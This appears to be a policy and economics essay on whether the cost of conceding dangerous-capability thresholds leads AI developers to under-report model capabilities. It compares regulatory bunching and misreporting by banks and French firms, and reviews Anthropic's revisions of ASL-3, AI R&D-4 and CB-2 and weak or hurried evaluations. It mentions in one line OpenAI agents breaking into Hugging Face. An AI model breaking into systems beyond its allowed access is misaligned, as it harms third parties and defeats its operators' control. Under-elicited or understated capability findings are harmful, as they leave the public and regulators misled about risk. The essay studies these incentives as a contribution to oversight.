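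Anthropic would still owe most of its computing bills if a government stopped it from selling a model. By the end of September it had committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all on computing and infrastructure.

### How investors responded

On November 10, Anthropic offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each (Anthropic, 2026). Investors sought several times that number, and the company sold 980 million at $83. The sale raised $81.3 billion and valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. A private funding round shortly before the June order had valued it at $965 billion.

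| Date in 2026 | Share price |
|---|---|
| November 18, offering price | $83.00 |
| November 19, first day's close | $97.17 |
| November 25, after a fall | $73.85 |
| November 30, close | $106.45 |
| December 3, record close | $121.04 |

The first-day gain came while the wider market fell by more than 2%, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever, joining trillion-dollar club*. Investors bought the shares after reading about government retaliation, data retention and a delay to the next model, so none of these deterred enough buyers to make the sale fail. The sceptics quoted in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) had other objections. Will Hobbs of the investment firm Brooks Macdonald thought the price was too high given the uncertainty about competition and the size of the market. The investor Ken Fisher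 thought there would be better times to buy.

Investors may have rewarded Anthropic for demonstrating a dangerous ability. On November 30, the company published four papers on theoretical attacks it had found, using its models, against two widely used encryption algorithms. Three days later, its shares reached their record close. CoinGape's *Anthropic Stock Surges Nearly 9%, Reaches New All-Time High* reported that analysts saw commercial potential in the research, and that shares in cybersecurity companies jumped the same day. But CoinGape is a cryptocurrency news site, and it also cited the prospect of Anthropic joining the Nasdaq-100 index. Index funds would then have to buy more than $12 billion of the shares, by a JPMorgan estimate reported in *Anthropic Aktie* (2026).

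Investors may have taken the risk into account even though the offering succeeded. If they valued Anthropic 1% lower because a government might ban another of its models, the company would be worth $15 billion less, about 30 times the half-billion dollars of sales lost in the earlier example of a 28-day delay. Nobody could detect a discount that small, because the share price often moves by several percent within hours. Investors' reaction could therefore be the largest part of a concession's cost, and it is also the hardest to measure.

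Anthropic investors who dislike costly safeguards can sell their shares, but they have little power to stop the safeguards. According to Mowshowitz, the founders collectively control a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, however many new shares the company issues.

### What the revenue record can show

Anthropic has had ASL-3 safeguards in force since May 2025. Its annualised revenue, which is the revenue of a recent period scaled up to a full year, has grown enormously since then:

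| Date | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|
| End of 2025 | about $9 billion |
| Early May 2026 | about $47 billion |
| July 2026 | over $65 billion |
| September 30, 2026 | $71 billion |
| October 31, 2026 | $81 billion |

The first and third figures come from Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, the May figure from Anthropic's account as reported by Particle News, and the last two from the prospectus. Weiss Ratings cautions that annualised revenue is not an audited result. Anthropic appears to count the full value of some sales through cloud companies, while its competitors count only the share they keep, so its figures look larger by comparison.

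A company whose revenue grows fivefold in about four months is not suffering a crippling loss of customers, but the concession could still have cost Anthropic a lot of money. Nobody can observe the sales it would have made otherwise. If the safeguards had lost it a tenth of its sales, its annualised revenue in May would have been about $52 billion without the safeguards, instead of $47 billion. Revenue would have grown just as fast as it did, despite a loss of about $5 billion a year.

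ASL-3 was also an easy test because its classifiers screen for requests about weapons, which programmers almost never make. The record up to May is therefore weak evidence about safeguards that interrupt coding, as Fable 5's cyber classifiers do.

The later figures also cover those safeguards, but too much else changed at the same time to isolate their effect. Annualised revenue rose by at most $6 billion between July and the end of September, when Fable 5's classifiers and the 30-day data rule were in force, and then by $10 billion in October alone. By October, customers could buy Opus 5.5, which is about as capable as Fable 5 in some fields and exempt from the data rule. The faster growth is equally consistent with the safeguards having held sales back and with customers preferring a better model, which is how Mowshowitz explains the improvement he expected.

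OpenAI, Anthropic's closest competitor, has made similar concessions since July 2025, so Anthropic can't use it as a comparison without safeguards. Anthropic could learn more from its own records by comparing customers whose work often triggers the classifiers with otherwise similar customers whose work rarely does, and checking whether their spending grew at different rates after each new safeguard.

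## Firms that stay just below a regulatory line in other industries

Economists who study other industries can't observe what a company would have earned without a rule either. They can instead look at how much companies give up to stay below the line at which a rule starts to apply. Several studies have found unusually many companies just below such lines, but some of those companies were actually above the line and had misreported their position.

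### How a notch works

A notch is a point where one more unit of something causes a sudden jump in cost. Suppose a firm earns a profit of 2 per unit of size but must pay a lump sum of 10 once it reaches size 100. Just under 100, it earns almost 200. At 103, it earns 206 but pays 10, leaving 196, so it would do better to stay just under 100.

| Size without the rule | Profit at that size, after the lump sum | Profit just under 100 | Better choice |
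|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 192 | almost 200 | Stay under 100 |
| 103 | 196 | almost 200 | Stay under 100 |
| 105 | 200 | almost 200 | About equal |
| 110 | 210 | almost 200 | Grow and pay |

Every firm that would otherwise be between 100 and 105 earns more by staying just under 100. Economists call the resulting cluster "bunching."

An economist who doesn't know the lump sum can work it out from the firm at 105, which earns the same whether it stays under 100 or not. By staying under, this firm would give up 5 units worth 2 each, so the lump sum must be 10. If the firm that earned the same either way were at 120 instead, the lump sum would be 40.

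*Bunching* (Kleven 2016) distinguishes notches from kinks, where each further unit costs more but the total cost doesn't jump. If the firm instead paid 10% of its profit on units above 100, it would pay 0.6 at size 103 and keep 205.4, so it would have no reason to shrink. Kinks can also cause bunching, but mainly among firms that would have gained little from growing further anyway.

A capability threshold is closer to a notch. A developer that concedes its model has crossed the line has to add classifiers, strengthen security and limit sales at about the same time, however narrowly the model crossed it. Duties that grew gradually with capability would be closer to a kink.

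### Counting the firms near the line

Suppose there would be 40 firms in each unit of size without the rule. The 200 firms that would have been between 100 and 105 now stay just under 100, so an economist who counts firms by size finds 200 extra firms below the line and a gap above it. Dividing the 200 extra firms by 40 gives a gap of 5 units. If the profit per unit is 2, the rule costs 10.

Real data don't show how many firms would have been near the line without the rule. Economists estimate the number by fitting a smooth curve to the counts of firms at sizes well away from the line and extending it across the sizes in between. For company sizes they often use a power law, in which the number of firms falls by the same proportion each time size doubles.

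This method assumes that, without the rule, the number of firms would vary smoothly with size, although round numbers such as 50 or 100 can attract firms anyway. It also assumes that nothing else changes at the same size; otherwise the estimate mixes several costs together. Finally, firms need enough control over their size to stop at the line. In practice some end up in the gap just above it, perhaps because they are still growing towards a larger size.

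The number of extra firms depends on both the cost of the rule and what firms lose by staying below the line, so the number alone doesn't give the rule's cost. If firms lose almost nothing by staying below, even a cheap rule can cause a lot of bunching. Estimating the cost also requires data that show each firm's true size, and that assumption failed in the best-known case, French firms at 50 employees.

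### American banks and public companies

The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 imposed extra rules on US banks once their assets passed $10 billion, and more at $50 billion. In *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2023) used the bunching of banks below these two lines to estimate what the rules cost. They looked for the marginal bank, which would lose as much by holding down its assets as by complying, like the firm at 105 in the example. According to Columbia Business School, they used 19 years of bank reports from before and after the law.

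The estimated costs were substantial but significantly lower than what banks had reported. Columbia Business School says banks can use exaggerated figures to argue for deregulation.

Most of what is known about the cost of conceding a dangerous capability threshold comes from AI developers, which is a reason for caution. A developer may overstate the cost to look as though it has sacrificed a lot for safety, or to persuade lawmakers that stricter rules would be ruinous.

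Many US disclosure and internal governance rules for public companies apply only when a company's public float, the value of the shares held by outside investors, exceeds a set amount. In *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022) found significant bunching of companies below several of these thresholds. They estimated the total cost of complying at 4.1% of the median company's market value.

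The researchers also compared company sizes with those in the years before the rules, according to Columbia Business School. This helps separate the effect of the rules from a preference for round numbers, because companies that favored a number for other reasons should have favored it before the rules too.

A company can stay under the line by borrowing money instead of selling new shares, which may keep its float low while its business grows as planned. It has complied with the law and reported its float correctly, but the rule has hardly changed what it does. Companies give up little by avoiding the line this way, so they are more likely to bunch just below it.

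Regulatory costs can also influence companies near a line without deciding larger questions, such as whether to be public. The number of public companies in the United States has fallen since the 1990s, but Ewens and colleagues found that heavier regulation explains only a small part of the decline. Similarly, the cost of conceding a threshold could influence a developer's borderline decisions about a model without leading the developer to give up frontier AI.

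### French firms at 50 employees

French companies take on many new duties when they reach 50 employees. They have to set up a profit-sharing scheme, a health and safety committee, and a works council, which is an elected body through which employees deal with management. Dismissing ten or more people at once also becomes more expensive.

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) studied French firms' tax records from 1995 to 2007 in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*. In manufacturing, the number of firms spikes at 49 employees and drops sharply at 50. They estimate that the number follows a power law again from about 59 employees, but stays lower than the pattern among smaller firms would predict.

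From these distortions they inferred that the duties cost about as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. In their model, hiring the 50th employee costs a firm an extra fifth of one worker's annual wage, and each employee after that costs an extra 2.3% of a wage. They estimated the total loss at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely to offset the cost.

Other evidence suggested that firms were deliberately staying small. About 12% of firms with 49 employees had the same number a year later, compared with 4% of firms with 47 and 2% of firms with 52. Annual hours per worker rose by around 3.6% just below the 50-employee line, possibly because managers were giving existing staff more work instead of hiring. The economists Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen found that the extra burden at 50 employees reduced innovation, measured by patent applications, among firms just below the line, according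 to a summary by the think tank ITIF (2021).

### Staying small or appearing small

Most of this evidence relied on the employee counts that firms reported on their tax returns. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, recalculated those counts from social security payroll records, which are much harder to manipulate because firms have to declare each employee individually. The spike at 49 employees disappeared in the recalculated figures.

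The researchers then compared the number of employees each firm declared with the number in its payroll records. Even far from the line, the two matched exactly for only 10% to 20% of firms, so many firms were probably just careless. But the share that declared too few employees rose from about 50% to 70% around the line.

The size of the errors was more revealing, because carelessness wouldn't produce the pattern they followed. The share of firms that left out exactly one employee jumped at a true size of 50, the share that left out exactly two jumped at 51, and the pattern continued for firms more than 20 employees over the line. In each case, the missing employees brought the declared number down to exactly 49.

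Askenazy and colleagues also considered whether the tax returns might be right and their own recalculation imprecise. Random errors could have spread a real spike at 49 across neighbouring sizes. If so, some firms would have appeared to declare too many employees in the same stepped pattern, for example exactly one too many at a recalculated size of 48, but the researchers found no such steps.

Firms gained something by declaring 49, because in practice their legal duties followed the declared number:

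| | By declared number of employees | By number recalculated from payroll records |
|---|---|---|
| Spike at 49 | Yes | No |
| Share of firms with a works council | Jumps from about 25% to 60% at the line | Practically no jump |
| Share of firms paying out under profit-sharing | Jumps at the line | No jump |

The legal requirement to have a works council depends on a different count, which converts part-time jobs into full-time equivalents and covers many months. Employees and unions rarely have the information to calculate it. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) point out in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* that a union looking for companies without a works council has to rely on public sources, which show the declared number.

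Declaring too few employees was also cheap. The number usually did not affect a firm's taxes, so a false number brought no fine. After 2010 it affected how one tax was divided between towns, but the fine was only €200 per missing employee. The duties cost a typical firm tens of thousands of euros.

Garicano and colleagues doubted that misreporting could explain much, because firms risked heavy fines and possible prison sentences, and there were many inspectors, about one for every 100 firms with ten or more employees. Askenazy and colleagues replied that the labour and social security inspectors look for workers whom a firm hasn't declared at all, and aren't concerned with the total on its tax return.

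Garicano and colleagues also argued that firms just below the line invest more per worker, and that these firms had no reason to misstate their investment. But if a firm with 53 employees declares 49, and the calculation uses the declared number, the firm will seem to invest about 8% more per worker than it does. The same error could make these firms look unusually productive.

The spike at 49 employees therefore looks mostly like misreporting. The cost of the duties is less settled. Garicano and colleagues found a weaker jump in the social security data but estimated a similar cost, because their estimate depends mainly on the lower number of firms well above 50. Askenazy and colleagues found that firms that under-declared their staff grew about as fast as others, which suggests that the threshold limited the growth of few of them.

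Avoiding a size threshold and misreporting size cause different harms. If a firm really stays at 49 employees, the economy loses the jobs and output it would have added. If it grows to 53 but declares 49, little output is lost, but its employees may go without the works council and profit-sharing they are entitled to.

### Banks that measure their own risk

Researchers could catch the French firms because someone else held a record of the true number, but nobody keeps such a record of what an AI model can do. Banks that use their own models to estimate their risk are a closer comparison.

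Under the international Basel rules, banks have to fund part of their lending and trading with equity, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. Riskier business requires more equity, and large banks can often use their own estimates of the risk. A bank that reports less risk can therefore do more business with the same equity. Houben (2018), in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, explains that regulators usually rely on the banks' figures because banking is too complex for regulators to analyze themselves.

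These requirements mostly rise with the estimated risk instead of jumping at one line, so they are not a typical notch. But they resemble capability thresholds in a more important way, because the company itself makes the measurement that its costs depend on.

In *The limits of model-based regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) studied individual loans in Germany, which introduced model-based regulation in stages. They found that banks systematically under-reported risk, and did so more when they had more to gain. In an earlier version of the study, they reported that actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage point higher than the banks' estimates, or 5 to 10 more defaults per 1,000 loans.

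Similar problems affect how banks report the risk of trading losses. A bank reports a level of loss that it expects to exceed only rarely, such as on one trading day in 100. If its losses exceed that level much more often, it has probably set the level too low. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk*, counted these excess losses at banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013. Excess losses became substantially more common in the quarter after a bank's equity fell. In the paper's first draft, Begley and colleagues estimated that a typical fall in equity, of one standard deviation, tripled the number of excess losses.

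Bad luck could explain some of this, since a bank in trouble may lose equity and then suffer further unexpected losses. The researchers tested for deliberate under-reporting at a point in the Basel rules where its expected benefit changes abruptly. The results supported their view that banks were under-reporting to save equity. Under-reporting was also worse when the whole financial system was under stress, and the World Economic Forum's *Is bank risk under-reported?* (2015) concluded that banks' own figures are least informative when accuracy matters most.

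Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, compared banks' risk estimates for the same borrowers, which they could do without waiting for losses. They used syndicated loans, in which several banks lend to one borrower and each estimates the risk separately. Banks with less equity gave lower estimates, even after the researchers allowed for lasting differences between banks, such as some always being more optimistic. The effect was stronger for loans that were large, risky or hard for outsiders to assess.

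The interest rates that banks charge also reflect their view of a borrower's risk. Plosser and Santos found that the risk estimates banks with little equity gave regulators were a poorer guide to those rates than the estimates from banks with more equity. The low-equity banks' estimates therefore seem to have left out information that the banks used to set rates.

Banks can also honestly disagree about a loan's risk. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, compared estimates from nine large US banks for the same loans. The estimates varied widely, but only a few banks gave systematically higher or lower estimates than the rest. A single low estimate is therefore weak evidence that a bank is deliberately understating risk. This is consistent with Plosser and Santos, because a bank whose estimates are average overall may still lower them when it is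 short of equity.

A bank can report less risk without falsifying anything by choosing a more lenient simulation method or a calmer period of past data, and it may have a defensible technical reason for the choice. A French manager who counts 53 employees and reports 49 has made a false statement, but a bank that picks the most convenient of several acceptable models may sincerely believe its estimate.

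### Applying the evidence to AI

Economists can't use bunching to find out whether AI developers keep their models, or their findings, just below a threshold. Garicano and colleagues had about 200,000 manufacturing firms to count, but only about a dozen companies have published safety frameworks, and each releases a few leading models a year. Even with many more models, economists would have little reason to expect a smooth curve, because capability can rise abruptly from one model to the next.

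Capability also has no common unit of measurement. Employee counts are comparable across French firms, but each AI developer judges its models against its own thresholds. Some lines in AI law, such as California's $500 million in revenue, could in principle lead firms to cluster just below them, as in other industries, but the expensive safeguards depend on capability.

The bank studies are more useful because they don't require every firm to face the same line. They compare each bank's own estimate with what happened later or with other estimates of the same thing. A similar comparison could work for AI if several independent groups assessed the same model as the developer. As with banks, a single case where the developer's finding was lower than the others would mean little, but a pattern across many models could be informative.

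Checking findings against later events would be much harder for an AI developer than for a bank, which learns within a few years how many borrowers have defaulted. If a developer wrongly finds that its model can't help someone make a biological weapon, there may be no sign of the mistake until an attack, and most likely nobody will attempt one with that model. The developer can therefore repeat the mistake for years without learning of it.

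Developers also have much less reason than a French manager to hold back real growth. Staying at 49 employees means forgoing a few workers, but a developer that holds back capability gives up what its customers pay for. Programmers need a model that can find and fix software flaws, and much of the same skill is useful to attackers, so keeping a model below a cybersecurity threshold could make it worse at programming. A finding that the model is below the threshold doesn't affect its performance, so a developer can lower reported capability more easily than real capability.

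Actually keeping a model below the threshold is more practical when few customers need the dangerous ability. A developer could, for example, leave some virology papers out of the training data and lose few sales. If the ability was really gone, the developer would be serving the threshold's purpose, unlike a French firm that turns away workers to stay below a regulatory line. The burden of conceding can thus encourage a developer to remove a danger, but it can also encourage a developer to report that the danger is absent without removing it, which leaves the public unprotected.

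An AI developer could keep a finding below a capability threshold without lying, much as a bank can lower its reported risk through its choice of risk model. Staff could spend less time trying to get the AI model's best performance, choose a harder test, or give more weight to the expert who was unimpressed. Each decision might be defensible, and staff might not notice that all of them made a below-threshold finding more likely. This is easiest when the evidence is unclear about whether the model has crossed the threshold.

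The comparison with banks may also exaggerate the problem. In their first draft, Begley and colleagues suggested that banks under-report risk partly to look safe to investors and trading partners. AI developers, by contrast, want to look capable. Anthropic and OpenAI have also conceded thresholds as a precaution, which is hard to explain if they always put saving money first.

In the bank studies, banks under-reported risk more when they had more to gain, when they were short of equity and when outsiders found the risk hard to assess. This suggests that cost is more likely to influence an AI developer's findings when a threshold requires expensive safeguards, when the developer is under financial or competitive pressure and when only the developer can test for the danger. The studies don't provide an estimate of how often this happens.

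## Signs that cost has influenced developers' findings

The most direct evidence comes from Holden Karnofsky, who led the February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's safety framework. He wrote that the company's risk assessment had been under "distortive pressures".

Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to find that Anthropic's models lacked the abilities described in two high thresholds of its old policy, and that its safeguards were on track. One threshold covered substantial help to the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state, and the other covered a dramatic acceleration of AI research. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross them within two years. Staff generally understood that the company would then need security against state-backed thieves, and Karnofsky thought it could achieve this in time only by pausing or nearly pausing. A finding that a model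 had crossed either threshold could have been "extremely damaging to the company", and he saw little public benefit in it.

Karnofsky added that he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls. His account is good evidence that the pressure existed, since an insider gains little by admitting it, but much weaker evidence about whether the pressure changed anything. He named no finding that would have come out differently, and people under pressure often don't notice its effect on their judgement. He also had a reason to stress the pressure, because he used it to argue for the rewrite he was leading.

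Williams and Freund describe the same incentive. Crossing a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed it, and the public could have got a misleading picture of the risk. But they present this as one of Anthropic's own justifications for the rewrite and refer readers to Karnofsky for the details, so their account is not independent evidence.

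Karnofsky remembers the work on ASL-3 quite differently, as urgent and focused. Resisting jailbreaks was an ambitious goal that proved achievable. The security goal was also achievable, but only under an interpretation he considered not very ambitious. For the higher levels, Anthropic could either try projects that were unlikely to succeed or improve security gradually and hope it wouldn't have to meet the requirements soon. If he is right, the pressure on findings depends more on whether a company can put the safeguards in place at all than on exactly how demanding they are.

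### Cheaper safeguards for Claude Opus 4

A developer can reduce the cost of conceding a threshold, without changing its finding, by relaxing the safeguards that the finding requires. On May 14, 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard. The earlier version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state had compromised them.

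Anthropic argued that employees stealing model weights mattered little to the dangers ASL-3 was meant to address. With weapons, it worried that many people might use an unguarded model, and it thought a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to cause this. With automated research, it worried that a model might sabotage the company from inside, which doesn't require stealing the weights.

An outside critic replied that people might steal a valuable model for other reasons and then let it spread. Criminals also often break in by taking over an employee's account, so it is hard to stop them without limiting what employees can access. The critic suspected that Anthropic's security met the new standard but not the old one, since the company would otherwise have had little reason to change the standard days before a release.

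The revision could also have innocent explanations. Anthropic may have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep. Its staff had disagreed about whether ASL-3 was supposed to stop such insiders, so the revision may have settled that question.

Anthropic had earlier dropped another requirement, a 2023 promise to define ASL-4, the next level of safeguards, by the time it reached ASL-3. Lovely (2025), in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, pointed out that Anthropic released Opus 4 without fully defining ASL-4. It had published capability thresholds, but not the "warning sign evaluations" it had also promised. A spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic gave a further reason in its log for March 2025, that thresholds "do not naturally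 come grouped in discrete levels".

Both changes made it easier for Anthropic to concede the threshold for Opus 4, which it did. If cost influenced Anthropic here, it led the company to weaken the safeguards rather than change its finding.

### The threshold for automated research

Anthropic's old policy also had a lower threshold for AI research, called AI R&D-4. A model would cross it if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic would then have to write an "affirmative case", a document identifying the main risks from models that pursue their own goals and explaining how the company had reduced them.

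On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold. It admitted that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and took judgements "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, its rewritten policy dropped the threshold. To cross the replacement, a model would have to be able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. As Williams and Freund note, Anthropic had previously used this measure for AI R&D-5, the higher of its two research thresholds, and the company no longer promised an affirmative case.

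Conceding AI R&D-4 for Opus 4.6 would have added little work, though the sequence looks suspicious. Anthropic had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published the Opus 4.6 report on the day it announced the finding. That report included much of what an affirmative case would contain.

The rewrite also introduced a threshold for models that could sabotage important work, such as the training of their successors. It replaced AI R&D-4, which Anthropic had said its models had not crossed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 calls the new threshold similar in spirit to AI R&D-4 but better matched to the danger, and estimates that several past models would cross it. For Anthropic's own models, though, the new threshold mainly requires the company to report on their abilities, its monitoring and the overall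 risk. Anthropic conceded more readily when conceding had lighter consequences, as Karnofsky's account would predict. But the definition had also changed, so the lighter consequences may not be the reason.

Anthropic revised the replacement threshold twice more. In April it specified that AI would have to double the pace of progress in AI capabilities, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. In July it excluded cases where AI only offsets a slowdown. For example, suppose a chip shortage would cut progress from 10 points a year to 5, but AI tools keep it at 10. The tools would have doubled the pace, but Anthropic wouldn't count this as crossing the threshold because progress would not have accelerated beyond its earlier trend.

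That argument is reasonable if the threshold is meant to detect runaway progress, as Anthropic says it is. The company also says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Still, both revisions ruled out a reading under which a model would have crossed the threshold more easily. A model can also cross it by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost, which is much harder than replacing one entry-level researcher.

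### Claude Mythos 5 and novel weapons

Anthropic revised CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, on May 26, 2026. The old wording covered models that could assist "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a page by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' documents. The new wording covers models that can substitute for world-leading specialists. ConductAtlas reports that Anthropic called this a clarification, while Anthropic wrote in its own log that the revision makes the threshold "better track the threat model of concern".

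Two weeks later, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did not cross the revised threshold. It judged the model too weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from critical errors to replace most kinds of world-class expert. But it thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up a well-resourced expert team developing a novel biological weapon and materially improve the team's chances of success. If ConductAtlas describes the old wording correctly, that capability comes close to meeting the old threshold, so the finding may have depended on the revision.

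Anthropic's strongest evidence that Mythos 5 might cross CB-2 came from a harmless exercise in plant biology. Six biologists with doctorates, three plant disease specialists and three general microbiologists, each worked with an expert in using language models. Each pair had 16 hours to design a way to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

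This result suggests that the model made up for the generalists' lack of specialist knowledge, but only six teams took part. If all six had been equally good, generalists would have taken the top two places one time in five by chance. Every team also used the model, so the 72.5 days is the graders' estimate, not a measurement. Anthropic could reasonably have given the exercise more weight or less. It did accept that replacing a world-class expert "may now be possible in a few areas".

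The finding made little difference to Anthropic's safeguards. Under the rewritten policy, conceding CB-2 would have required it to extend its existing protections to more uses and to advise policymakers on the most worrying threats. It put new biology classifiers on Fable 5 anyway, despite the considerable burden on biologists. A concession could still have been awkward because of Anthropic's security. Anthropic recommends that the industry protect models that reach CB-2 with security near SL4, and it thought a determined and highly sophisticated state could have a significant chance of obtaining Mythos 5's unprotected biological abilities. Conceding CB-2 would have meant admitting that its security fell short of its own recommendation.

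In September, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 as well, "with some uncertainty", and kept the same biological safeguards on the public version.

Anthropic narrowed ASL-3 security, removed AI R&D-4 and revised CB-2, each within about two weeks of a decision about a model. The timing is weaker evidence for the 2026 changes, because Anthropic introduced five leading models between February and June and revised its policy almost monthly, so many revisions would have fallen close to a release by chance. It matters more whether staff had seen test results for Mythos 5 when they drafted the new CB-2 wording. They had probably seen some, because the release was two weeks away.

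### One trial, two defensible conclusions

Honest assessors can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, even after a large and careful experiment. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

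The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with the models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%). Two more successes in the first group would have put it ahead. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rates was 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut a novice's chances by three-quarters or more than doubled them.

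The trial was too small for such a difficult set of tasks. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them. With as few successes as they saw, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results favoured the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people succeeded with the models and 55.3% without them, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. More people in the group with the models also reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues then pooled all the tasks and estimated that the models made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a test planned in advance.

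An assessor could conclude that these models were below a threshold for helping novices. About 95% of the participants with access to them failed, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended wrong materials. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

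Another assessor could just as reasonably refuse to rule the threshold out. The participants had only four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of those with access to them never uploaded an image for help. A determined attacker might use the models better and have more time than the study's eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

More data wouldn't fully settle the matter, because Anthropic's threshold for non-novel weapons is "significantly" helping someone, with no number given. One assessor might take this to mean a 50% better chance of success, and another a threefold improvement. The pooled range includes the first figure but not the second, so the first assessor would still be in doubt after the same trial that reassured the other.

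The trial's advisory board included a representative from each of two funders, one of which was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group formed by AI developers. The researchers consulted the funders about the design but gave them no authority over it. They also registered their main measure in advance, which made it harder to choose a convenient one afterwards.

### Precaution when safeguards were ready

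Participants in the trial could use Claude Opus 4 and, from August, GPT-5. Anthropic and OpenAI had already conceded a biological threshold for these models as a precaution, without proof that novices could do much with them. A company that consistently let cost decide its findings would have waited for that proof. The trial did not provide it, and Anthropic could then have tried to justify removing the safeguards. Instead, it called the evidence on biological risk ambiguous and kept them.

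Applying ASL-3 to Opus 4 as a precaution may have cost Anthropic relatively little, though. The company had begun preparing ASL-3 when its latest model was Claude Sonnet 3.7, which didn't require it. It had the classifiers and security controls ready by the time staff were unsure whether Opus 4 needed them. By early 2026, the newest classifiers added only about 1% to computing costs.

This doesn't prove that Anthropic conceded because the safeguards were cheap. Its policy required them in cases of doubt, so it had good reason to prepare them early. Even an honest company would rarely concede before its safeguards were ready, because it would normally finish them before releasing the model. The more revealing cases are when a developer is in doubt and its safeguards aren't ready.

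In August 2026, OpenAI conceded a dangerous capability threshold for Astra as a precaution and stopped some of its research, at what it called great cost. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that developers are cautious only when caution requires little sacrifice. But OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face the month before, so a reassuring finding would have been hard to defend in public.

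The main doubtful cases don't line up neatly with cost:

| Doubtful case | Developer's decision | What conceding involved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, biology | Conceded | Running safeguards that Anthropic had already prepared |
| ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, biology | Conceded | Safeguards before release |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, cybersecurity | Conceded | Classifiers and a delay to full API access |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, long-range autonomy | Found below | Extra safeguards against misalignment |
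| Claude Opus 4.6, automated research | Found below | A written case on risks, much of which Anthropic published anyway |
| Claude Mythos 5, novel weapons | Found below | Wider biology safeguards, many of which Anthropic applied anyway |
| Astra, cybersecurity | Conceded | Stopping some research |

The autonomy finding for GPT-5.3-Codex best fits the suspicion that cost influences developers' findings, because OpenAI had no definitive way to measure the ability and the finding spared it from adding safeguards. With Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5, Anthropic did much of the work that conceding the threshold would have required, but without conceding it. Saving money on safeguards is therefore a poor explanation for those findings, and avoiding the admission itself is a better one.

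### Telling influence from honest doubt

If the consequences of a finding influence developers' conclusions, a developer should reach different conclusions from similar evidence when those consequences change. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite came close to testing this by removing the implied pause. Karnofsky expected staff to find it easier to be honest about risk once they no longer faced unreasonable consequences for certain conclusions. Since then, Anthropic has conceded the sabotage threshold but has found Mythos 5 below both CB-2 and the threshold for automated research. This could mean that the old consequences had little influence on its findings, or that the revised thresholds were harder to cross. Anthropic changed the consequences and the wording together, so nobody can separate their effects.

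When outsiders agree with a developer's finding, it is less likely that cost influenced it. METR tested Mythos 5 and reached conclusions consistent with Anthropic's finding on automated research. METR doesn't bear the cost of a concession, so its agreement is stronger evidence than another opinion from inside the company. For CB-2, Anthropic had outside biologists and a team from the consultancy Deloitte rate the model's abilities, but Anthropic decided what those ratings meant for the threshold.

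Weak or hurried tests tend to underestimate a model's capabilities. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had left out basic ways of getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. Lovely cites a Financial Times report from April 2025 that OpenAI had cut its safety testing time from months to days. The cause of such weaknesses may be an oversight or a wish to release the model sooner. To tell which, an investigator would need internal records, such as what the testers recommended before managers decided and who asked for the tests to end.

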